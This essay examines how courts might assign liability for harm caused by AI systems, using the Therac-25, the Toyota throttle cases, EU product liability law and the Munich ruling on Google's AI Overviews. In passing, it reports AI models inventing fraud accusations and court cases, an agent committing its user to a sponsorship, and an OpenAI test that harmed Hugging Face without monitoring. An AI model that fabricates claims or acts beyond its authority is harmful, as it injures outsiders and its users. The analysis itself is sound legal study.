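Software that detects one disease in one type of image is fairly similar to a drug, because the maker can freeze the software's weights, state its intended use and test it on a sample of the patients it will be used on. A general model differs in several ways.

| | Prescription drug | General AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | A compound that stays the same | A version that an update may soon replace |
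| Intended use | The conditions on the label | Almost any request |
| Test sample | Patients with the condition | Prompts that may not resemble future requests |
| Usual route to harm | The patient's own body | An answer someone believes, or an action through a tool |
| Who approves each use | A doctor | Often nobody except the user |

The drug column simplifies medical practice. Doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions that aren't on its label, and London notes that their patients often differ from those in the trials. But a chatbot can behave differently when a user rephrases a request, and some users search for ways to make it harm strangers. Neither problem arises with a pill, so a trial of 3,000 people is better evidence about the next patient than 3,000 test prompts are about the next request to a chatbot.

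Warnings are also much less useful when the harm falls on outsiders. Someone offered a risky vaccine can read the warning and refuse, and if they accept, they get the benefit as well as the risk. The Munich publishers had no such choice. Google's argument that users know AI answers can be wrong in effect relies on a warning label, but warning the person searching does not protect the firm that the answer accuses. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests either.

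Developers would also find it hard to show that their products are unavoidably unsafe. A patient with rabies had no safer way to survive, but a search engine can show ordinary links instead of a summary that would accuse a named company of fraud. Under the Arkansas test, a court would ask whether such a change was feasible and still served the product's purpose.

In other ways, AI developers are better placed than drug makers. They can run millions of trials without endangering anyone, as long as they isolate the system properly. If they have kept the right records, they can also rerun an accident with one part of the input changed, which drug makers can't do with a patient's heart attack.

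As in medicine, people can be responsible for releasing a product if they know how often it causes harm. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000 and a million people take it, its maker should expect about 100 serious reactions. The maker can't predict which patients will react, and perhaps can't explain why they do, but it can decide whether the drug's benefit justifies the reactions, warn doctors and look for a safer dose. Matthias's elevator manufacturer can likewise decide whether to sell elevators that will sometimes strand a passenger.

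A general model may have no single rate to base the decision on, as the very different results of AISI's and OpenAI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra showed. Releasing a model for uses unlike any its developer has tested is like selling a drug for a disease it has never been tried on. A drug company that did this couldn't excuse itself by saying nobody knew how often the drug would injure people, because it chose to sell the drug before finding out.

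## How was blame assigned when complex software failed?

Courts and regulators dealt with software that its victims could not understand long before large language models existed. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, began selling it in late 1982. Hospitals installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses.

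Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together what happened from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so outsiders know only part of how AECL developed the software.

The machine fired a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, it used a weak beam and spread it over the area with magnets. For deeper tissue, it used a far stronger beam and placed a metal target in its path to turn the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, and its third position held a mirror and an ordinary light that helped the operator line up the patient. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire without the target in front of it.

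| Date and place | Injury | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Severe burns near the collarbone | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Overdose to the hip | Blamed a small switch, though its engineers could not reproduce the failure |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Striped burn on the hip, later a chronic ulcer | Wrote that neither the machine nor the operator could have caused it |
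| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) instead of 180; the patient died five months later | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Radiation injury to the brain; the patient died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86; the patient died in April | Found a second software fault after a week of checking the hardware |

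### Eight seconds in Tyler

The operator in Tyler had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also indicated an underdose, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient had in fact received a huge overdose, and the second beam hit him as he was getting up to find help.

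Leveson and Turner explain the fault using the description AECL later gave the FDA. Several parts of the program ran at the same time and communicated by changing shared values in memory.

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program recorded that the operator had finished entering data.
2. One routine read the mode, still "x", chose the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
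3. During those eight seconds the routine was supposed to watch for corrections. Because of a mistake in the code, it stopped watching after the first magnet.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over. The screen now showed the correct mode.
5. A different routine read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.

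The machine now had its beam set for X-rays and its turntable set for electrons, and the software apparently never checked whether the two settings matched. The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The operator had become fast enough only through long practice, and the clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first accident.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the March accident and could not reproduce the message. After the April accident, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, and the operator repeated what she had typed until they found that the message depended on typing speed. Hager then practised until he could produce the fault at will. He identified the kind of failure and the conditions for it by experimenting with the machine, without examining its code. Reading the code later explained why typing speed mattered.

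### A counter that returned to zero

The last accident had a different cause. Before each treatment, a routine ran several hundred times while the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, and each time it added one to a counter. If the counter was zero, the program skipped its check that the turntable was in the right place.

The counter occupied one byte of memory, and the largest number that fits in a byte is 255. The next addition gives

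255 + 1 = 256 ≡ 0 (mod 256)

On every 256th pass, the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In Yakima, the operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment, with the turntable still positioned for the mirror and light. The full beam came on with no target in place. AECL repaired this by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero number each time instead of adding one.

Anyone who has learned to program can understand this mistake, but neither AECL nor the hospitals found it in several years of use. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the same fault had probably caused the accident in Hamilton eighteen months earlier, which AECL had blamed on the switch.

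### What AECL had been told

Matthias holds a coder responsible for every error in his program. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, so on Matthias's view he would be the obvious person to blame. But Leveson and Turner think the particular errors in the code mattered less than AECL's decision to rely on the software to protect patients.

The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had the same timing fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started making unusual typing mistakes, sometimes three times a week. The fault was only a nuisance there because independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on. AECL chose not to duplicate all of those protections in the Therac-25. Its 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded software errors and put the probability that the computer would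 select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

AECL also received warnings. In September 1985 a consultant investigating the Hamilton accident recommended a separate sensor to confirm the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January. The company did not install one. After changing the switch, it told users that its modifications had reduced the hazard by a factor of at least 100,000. Staff in Yakima believed this, which was one reason they did not suspect the machine when their first patient developed a burn.

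Hager said that AECL's staff also told him in March 1986 that they knew of no overdoses. By then the company had dealt with the accident in Hamilton and written to Yakima denying that an overdose was possible, and the patient from Georgia had sued.

AECL could not have foreseen that an operator would press a button just as a counter returned to zero. But it could have foreseen that a program with sole control of a dangerous beam might fail in some way, and several people had told it what safeguards to add. To avoid the decisions that deserve blame, AECL needed to foresee only that general kind of failure.

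### How the accidents ended

The FDA learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. In May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL had already written to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape the switch open, but the FDA objected that the letter did not explain the danger. The FDA and AECL then argued over five versions of the plan. In February 1987, after the last accident, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. This recommendation stood until August.

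An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that repairing the known faults was not enough. His staff could not find every way the software might fail, and he was not convinced that the known faults were the only ones that could cause serious injury. The final plan therefore included the independent turntable sensor and a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, which could work even if the software had faults no one had found.

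The lawsuits were less informative. The family of the last Yakima patient settled out of court. In another case, lawyers wanted to question the programmer, who had left AECL in 1986, but the parties settled first. None of the employees questioned in that case could describe his education or experience. The settlements may have compensated the victims, but they did not determine who deserved blame.

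### Toyota's electronic throttle

In the 2000s many Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. In 2009 and 2010 the company recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator and some pedals were slow to spring back. Some drivers and their lawyers suspected the software. In these cars, sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer rather than a cable controlled the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine.

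The American road safety agency asked NASA's engineers to look for an electronic cause of the dangerous accelerations. In February 2011, after a ten-month study, NASA reported that it had found no electronic fault capable of causing them. It did not rule one out, explaining that no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could prove such complex software and electronics to be free of errors. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, was less careful and announced that there was no electronic cause.

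Lawyers for injured drivers later got their own experts access to Toyota's source code. A team led by Michael Barr, a specialist in software built into machines, studied it in a secured room. Barr presented their findings to an Oklahoma jury in October 2013, in Bookout v. Toyota. In 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car would not slow down. It left long skid marks and crashed into an embankment. Bookout was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

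Barr told the jury that one task in the program both controlled the throttle and ran many of the safety checks. If a corrupted value in memory stopped that task, the throttle could stay open and the checks would stop too. Another part of the system was supposed to detect that the task had stopped, but it did not do so reliably. In tests on a Camry, his team deliberately stopped the task and the throttle stayed open. He also criticised the program for having more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of it could change, making errors harder to trace.

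Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University testified about Toyota's engineering practices without having read the source code. He compared the company's design and safety process with what engineers expect for systems that can kill people. So the jury heard evidence about how Toyota built the software as well as what was in it.

Neither expert could show what had happened inside Bookout's car. A stopped task leaves no record once the driver restarts the engine. Stopping a task on purpose shows how the car responds, but not how often the task stops by itself. Toyota argued that the driver had made a mistake. The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others. That finding allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, but the parties settled for an undisclosed sum before it could.

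The verdict does not prove that the software caused the crash. Two weeks earlier, a jury in Los Angeles had cleared Toyota of liability for the death of Noriko Uno. Her family had argued mainly that the car lacked a system that lets the brake override the accelerator.

### Winning without finding the fault

Bookout's lawyers could point to a plausible fault, but other claimants had less evidence. The law has long had ways to help them. In the English case of Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man walking past. He could not say who had dropped it or how. The judges held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses when people are careful.

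Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The claimant must show that such an accident ordinarily happens only through negligence and that the defendant was responsible for the cause, usually because he controlled it. A jury may then infer that he was careless, though he can still produce evidence that he wasn't.

A related rule lets a jury infer that a product was defective, whether or not anyone was careless. The American Law Institute set it out in its third Restatement of Torts in 1998. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the evidence must show that it did not result solely from something else, such as misuse or poor maintenance. If the brakes of a new car fail on the way home from the dealer, the owner does not have to identify the broken part.

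Ida St. John, a driver in Georgia, relied on this kind of inference after her 2005 Camry crashed. Her experts could not identify the exact software fault or reproduce what she described. Toyota asked the federal court in California handling many of these cases to rule in its favour without a trial. In October 2013 Judge James Selna instead let her claim that the car was defective go to a jury. Applying Georgia law, he held that a jury could infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, including her account of the crash and the experts' evidence of weaknesses in the system. That December, Toyota and the lawyers for hundreds of other claimants began a process for settling their cases.

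These inferences can help someone injured by an AI system, since neither rule requires her to explain how the system works. The European Union has gone further and written presumptions of defect into its product liability law. But each inference depends on a shared idea of how a product without defects ordinarily behaves, and that is less obvious for a language model than for a car, which everyone expects to slow down when the driver brakes.

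*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) cites tests from earlier that year in which Google's AI Overviews contained mistakes about 10 per cent of the time. Google could argue that errors this common are normal for the technology and don't suggest carelessness. A claimant could reply that a product that is wrong one time in ten is defectively designed. The mistake alone would not settle this dispute, which would be about the error rate and whether Google could reasonably have lowered it.

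The inference is even harder to use when an AI agent makes a mistake, because a claimant has to address other possible causes and there are more of them. The mistake may come from the user's instructions, a hostile web page or another company's agent, while Toyota could blame only the driver, the floor mats and a few other things.

### Code that experts could read

The Therac-25's software was opaque to patients and hospitals mainly because AECL kept it from them. At a 1987 meeting, users asked for the source code and a printed record of what the machine had done. AECL refused to release the code and said the machine had too little memory to produce the record. Toyota's customers could not see the throttle software either. In both cases, trade secrecy made the software opaque to the victims, and a court or regulator could reduce that opacity by ordering the company to open its files.

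Once experts had access to the code, they could point to a line and explain why it was wrong. The counter should not have returned to zero, and one task should not have controlled both the throttle and most of its safety checks. They could also compare the code with published rules for writing safe software. A language model's weights contain no such line, and no published rule specifies what a weight should be. Experts might trace the cause of one answer with the methods of Lindsey and colleagues, but they would often fail.

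That is a loss for claimants, but the code was less decisive in these cases than it might seem. NASA's engineers and Barr's team both studied Toyota's software and reached different conclusions, and neither could say what had happened in a particular crash. Hager found the timing fault without the source code, while AECL had the code and insisted that overdoses were impossible.

Much of the strongest evidence concerned what people did. AECL had left out protections that its earlier machine had, tested the software poorly, kept few records of its design and dismissed reports of injuries. A court can look for the same failures at an AI company by asking for test plans, training records, staff messages about earlier incidents and decisions about which safeguards to switch on. OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring system on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack is evidence of this type,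 and a court can understand it without interpreting the model's weights.

In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge of wire fraud brought by the US Department of Justice, and admitted that it had misled the public about the floor mats and the sticking pedals. The case did not depend on whether the throttle software was sound. Prosecutors could show what Toyota's employees had known and what the company had announced.

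Investigators who can rerun an AI model from saved records have more to work with than Hager or Barr did. Hager had to rely on an operator's memory of which keys she had pressed, and Bookout's car kept no trace of the fault Barr described. But someone has to require the company to keep those records before an accident happens.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules like these, found in existing law on injuries, contracts and fraud, can deal with AI, and that special legislation often does more harm than good. The Toyota cases partly support his argument, because the courts applied rules far older than electronic throttles. The Therac-25 case supports it less. Hospitals kept using the machine while the first patient's lawsuit was pending, and regulators with specific powers over radiation equipment made AECL add the missing protections.

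### What the Munich court examined

The German ruling on Google's AI Overviews, LG München I (2026), shows how a court can deal with a trained model directly. The judgment is dated 28 May, though the press reported it in June. The court did not look inside the model, and no expert explained why the software had confused two publishers with other firms.

The court compared the overviews with the pages they linked to. One overview began with the word "Ja" ("yes"), described the publisher as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages contained the supposed connection with the other firms, and the first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. Google told The Decoder, in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that overviews are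 designed to "reflect" what is already on the web, but the court found that these ones had added something new and therefore treated them as Google's own statements.

To show that the connection was false, the publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no ties to those firms, and Google offered nothing specific to contradict it. On control, the court reasoned that Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and was the only one able to influence its algorithms. Google does control the product as a whole, since it can change it, restrict it or switch it off. But the court did not ask whether Google's engineers could have controlled this particular answer, which is what matters for Matthias's argument.

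The court did not have to consider what Google knew or could have predicted in January, when the overviews appeared, because the publishers wanted an order to stop the statements, and under German law a person who causes this kind of interference can be ordered to stop even if he is not at fault. The court added that Google could at least have checked its statements against the pages they were based on, but had not done so even after the publishers complained. They wrote to Google on 2 February, and on 10 February a search still produced a similar text. Two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

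The judges also considered what would happen if Google had to act only on obvious violations, as ordinary search engines do. The publishers could not have sued the websites, because the websites had never made the accusation. If the falsehood became clear only after a detailed check, Google would not have had to remove it either. The court called this a gap in the protection of people's rights and cited it as a reason to hold Google liable. This gap is close to the one philosophers describe. The court closed it for the purpose of stopping the harm, without requiring anyone to understand the model better.

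Schneier defends the same result by comparing AI with employees. If Google hired people to write its summaries, it would be responsible for their errors, and he sees no reason to treat software more leniently. He also cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline lost and was held liable for the discount the chatbot had promised. An employer's liability for its staff doesn't depend on knowing what they were thinking, so a model's opacity doesn't undermine this argument. But the comparison only helps a court decide who should pay, and an employer who pays for a clerk's carelessness may have done nothing blameworthy.

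The Munich ruling may not last, since Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management. Another German court, LG Berlin II (2026), ruled on a perfume distributor's complaint about AI-generated answers on imitation scents, and the law firm SKW Schwarz says the two courts took different approaches. The Munich order only prohibits Google from repeating the statements. To win damages for lost business under the ordinary German rule, the publishers would have to show that Google had acted intentionally or negligently, and the court would have to ask what Google's engineers knew or should have found out.

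## Does better understanding raise what the law expects of developers?

What Google's engineers should have found out depends partly on what anyone could have found out at the time. Research that makes models easier to understand can therefore weaken developers' excuse that they didn't know. European product liability law contains a defence that works in much the same way, which predates the philosophical argument about learning machines.

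### A defence for defects nobody could find

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its makers withdrew it in 1961. Families who sued for negligence had to prove that a company had been careless, although the company knew far more about the drug than they did. legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reproduces an English judgment that traces European product liability law to this scandal. Discussions began in 1969 or 1970 and ended with Directive 85/374 in 1985.

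The directive made producers strictly liable. An injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. A product was defective if it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect.

Under Article 7(e), a producer escaped liability if it could prove that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risks defence. It was meant to avoid discouraging innovation, but some governments thought it weakened consumer protection too much, so the directive let each country leave it out. The defence might even have helped the makers of thalidomide, if they could have shown that nobody then knew how to discover the danger.

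The defence resembles the opacity premise, except that the company has to prove it. The European Court of Justice clarified how much a company must prove in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The United Kingdom had reworded the defence to depend on whether a maker of similar products might "be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this would excuse any company that took its industry's usual precautions, and so turn strict liability back into negligence. The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British judges would read the law that way. But it explained that courts must consider the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the particular producer knew.

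The court's adviser had illustrated accessibility with two imaginary studies. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, one was American research published in English in an international journal. The other was similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that did not circulate outside the region. Only the first would be accessible. The firm adds that digital search was still at an early stage in 1997. Researchers now publish most interpretability research online and in English, so a developer could hardly call it inaccessible.

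A start-up that builds a product on another company's model therefore can't defend itself by saying that its small team had never read about a fault. If a published method would have revealed the defect, a large company also can't defend itself by saying that none of its competitors looks inside their models. Tools such as attribution graphs often fail to explain an answer, so it may be unclear whether the method would have worked. This doubt counts against the producer, which has to prove that the defect couldn't have been discovered.

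### The infected blood

In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), a High Court of Justice case, 114 people sought compensation for hepatitis C they had caught from blood transfusions or blood products since March 1988. Specialists had known since the 1970s that some donated blood transmitted this type of hepatitis. At first they had no test for the virus itself, and Britain did not begin routine screening until September 1991.

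The blood authorities argued that they could not have discovered the infection in the particular bag that reached a patient. Mr Justice Burton held that this did not entitle them to the defence. Once accessible information shows that some bags carry the infection, the risk is known, and a producer who continues to supply blood does so "at his own risk", even if he can't tell which bag will cause harm. The judge accepted that the defence could cover a fault affecting only occasional items, but only until information about the problem becomes accessible.

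He therefore treated foreseeing the kind of defect as enough to defeat the defence. The blood authorities had to pay even though they could not identify the next infected bag, just as Matthias's manufacturer could not predict which passenger the elevator would leave waiting. The claimants had not alleged negligence, so the case settles who pays for a known risk but not whether the authorities were to blame.

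Burton also held that a court deciding whether a product is defective should ignore whether the producer could have avoided the harm. English judges disagreed on this point in two later cases on hip implants, in 2016 and 2018. His view that a known risk falls outside the defence is consistent with a German decision about an exploding mineral-water bottle.

### Is an invented answer a defect?

Developers know that language models sometimes invent facts. On Burton's reasoning, a company can't use the development-risks defence merely because it couldn't tell which answer would be false. It might still use the defence for an undiscovered kind of failure, but only until someone publishes the discovery.

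The company could instead argue that its model isn't defective. An infected bag differed from the other bags, so Burton called it a "non-standard" product. Every copy of a language model has the same weights and the same tendency to invent things, so the model is more like a drug with a side effect. Burton accepted that such a product may not be defective if the public fully knows of the risk and accepts it. Google's argument that users know AI answers can be wrong is of this kind. But Burton thought that public knowledge and acceptance would require at least publicity and probably express warnings, and that even these might not be enough. Users also learn much less from a notice that answers may contain mistakes than from a drug label that gives the rate of each side effect.

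The company could also argue that false information is not a defective product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a painful skin reaction. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the European Union's new product liability directive likewise says that information is not a product, but the directive does cover software. If a chatbot invents a dangerous dose of a medicine, a court will have to decide whether the answer is mere information, like the horseradish advice, or a malfunction of the software that produced it.

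### What the new directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which the European Union corrected in May 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products.

| Question | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | The text does not mention it | Yes (article 4) |
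| When must the defect have been undiscoverable? | When the producer put the product into circulation | At that time or while the product was under the manufacturer's control (article 11) |
| Can the maker blame a change after sale? | Yes, if the defect probably arose later | Not for software, updates or missing safety updates under its control (article 11) |
| Must the maker hand over evidence? | Left to national law | Yes, once the claim is plausible (article 9) |
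| Who proves a technically complex defect? | The injured person | The injured person, but a court may have to presume it (article 10) |
| Can a country reject the defence? | Yes | Yes, but new exceptions must be for specific types of product (article 18) |

The period of control is especially important for AI because, under article 4, a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it at any time, so it keeps control for as long as it offers the service.

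Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027 with a fault that no known method can detect, and researchers publish a suitable method in June. If the fault injures someone in February, the defence may succeed. If it injures someone in December, the defence should fail, even if the weights are identical, because by then the company could have found the fault. A company might argue that the word "or" in article 11 means it only has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable in January, but on that reading the article's mention of the later period would serve no purpose.

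The law is less clear about models whose weights are public. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't replace the copies that other people are already running. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

A producer can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these were under the manufacturer's control. So a company that has learned how to repair a dangerous fault but leaves the old version running can't defend itself by saying that it sold the product before anyone knew of the fault. However, releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

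Under article 7, a court that assesses a product's safety must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. Matthias's manufacturer would therefore have a weak excuse if the elevator had learned to do something dangerous. The executive who missed his meeting would still get no compensation, because article 6 covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that people don't use for work.

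These limits exclude much of the harm that AI systems have recently caused. Only a natural person can claim under the directive, so the Munich publishers and Hugging Face could not have used it. Sebastian Heyneman is a natural person, but the sponsorship his agent agreed to did not injure him or damage his property.

### Evidence and presumptions

Article 9 lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. This power is useful in AI cases because a claimant would learn far more from a clear summary of the company's tests than from the model's weights.

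According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Reed Smith, the disclosure rules could greatly widen access to evidence in countries where courts traditionally order little disclosure. The firm warns that disclosure may include a company's communications with its in-house lawyers, which many European countries do not protect. If a company fails to disclose what the court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective.

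*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), written partly by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines imagined accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. It concludes that even if the company cooperated and provided its documents, training data and logs, an expert could have considerable difficulty proving what caused the harm. The paper attributes this partly to opacity and unpredictability, and partly to the fact that machine learning finds correlations without identifying causes.

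Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The company can then try to disprove them. Complexity alone is not enough, so a patient injured after following software's advice would still need some evidence that the software was probably defective, such as similar errors in other cases.

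Better interpretability could make this presumption harder for claimants to use. If a standard tool can trace a harmful answer to its cause, a company may argue that the claimant no longer faces excessive difficulties and should prove her case in the ordinary way. Whether that is fair would depend on who can afford to use the tool.

### Differences between countries

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass them. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it is not in the European Union.

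The development-risks defence is one of the main differences between the drafts, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Finland will continue to exclude it. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A patient injured by an undiscoverable fault in diagnostic software could therefore win compensation in Finland but not in Germany. Any other country that wants to exclude the defence for AI would have to justify this to the European Commission as proportionate and in the public interest.

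In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed a link between a company's fault and what its system did. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law after the 2026 incidents with AI agents. He says they consider some groups poorly protected, including businesses that suffer losses through a developer's experiments.

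### Radios on tugboats

Victims whom the product rules don't cover often have to show that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to meet the standard of care. The leading American case on whether an industry can set that standard for itself is The T.J. Hooper. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Weather reports on the radio would have warned the crews, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must decide what care requires.

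The law can therefore require a precaution even if every AI company neglects it. A claimant would have a strong case if the precaution was cheap and the company already had it, like the monitoring that OpenAI left unused before the Hugging Face attack. It would be harder to argue that a company should have used an expensive experimental method that often fails.

Hand later proposed a way to weigh such things. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if

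B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution prevents only a share s of the accidents, the comparison becomes

B < s × P × L

Suppose a new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 million loss, so the expected loss is $4 million. An audit of the model's internal workings costs $1 million.

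| Share of failures the audit prevents | Expected saving | Is skipping the audit negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.4 million | No |
| 25% | $1 million | The costs and savings are equal |
| 60% | $2.4 million | Yes |

The developer and the danger are the same in every row. If researchers improve the audit so that it prevents 60 per cent of failures instead of 10, the law starts to require it. A lower price could have the same effect, since even the weaker audit would be worth buying at $300,000.

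Better understanding can also reduce what the law requires. If engineers learn to train models with only a 0.5 per cent chance of the accident, the expected loss falls to $1 million. An audit that prevents 60 per cent of failures then saves $0.6 million, and the developer can reasonably skip it.

Real courts rarely have such figures. Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the burden is especially unclear for trained networks. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, no amount of effort would let a doctor check its findings by eye. A developer can't inspect a network line by line either. Htin worries that courts will rely on hindsight instead and assume that, because an accident happened, someone must have failed to take a precaution.

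He would fix B at the cost of following a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST. An unexplained injury would create a presumption of negligence, which the developer could rebut by showing that it had followed such a standard. This would make the law easier to predict, but a standard may lag behind research, just as the tug owners were slow to adopt radio. A developer could then follow the standard fully and still omit the one test that would have found the fault.

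*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts judge care by examining a system's safety architecture rather than the network's internals. A court doesn't need to know how an agent's model works to see whether the agent had to ask permission before deleting a database.

### Which harms should a developer foresee?

The Hand formula applies to harms that a reasonable company could have foreseen. English courts have long required only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords decided in his favour because it was foreseeable that a child might be burned by a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

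A year later, the Court of Appeal took a narrower view in Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964). An asbestos-cement lid slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted after a minute or two and burned a worker standing nearby. His employer could have foreseen a splash from the falling lid, but nobody then knew that great heat would make the lid release water, which turned to steam. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash and rejected his claim. Later experiments revealed the cause, so an employer who used such lids afterwards could not have argued that an eruption was unforeseeable.

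The two cases leave room to dispute how broadly to define an AI system's failure. A claimant would define it broadly, for example as a false statement about a company, while a developer would define it narrowly, as a kind of failure it may never have seen. Research into mechanisms weakens the developer's argument because it lets engineers foresee narrower kinds of failure, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answers about familiar names.

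Htin would speed up this process with a central database where companies report serious failures and near misses. Once a type of failure had appeared there often enough, every developer would have a duty to guard against it, and ignorance of the database would be no excuse. The data would also give courts better estimates of P.

### Can anyone calculate when a model will invent a case?

In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, a group of physicists and their co-authors make a stronger claim about foreseeability (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026). They argue that invented answers result partly from a deterministic mechanism with a calculable threshold, and conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. Their main example is Mata v. Avianca, the American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

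They represent the brief with four types of content, each of which is a short list of numbers.

| Type of content | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Neutral facts | (0.4, −0.3) |
| Correct law | (0.8, 0) |
| A novel legal question | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| Legal falsehood | (0.9, 0.5) |

At each step, the model calculates a weighted average of everything in the text so far. It multiplies this average by each type's numbers, adds up the products, and writes the type with the highest score. Given a prompt of facts and a novel question, it writes two pieces of neutral fact and six of correct law. Falsehood then scores 0.477 and correct law 0.472, so the model starts inventing cases.

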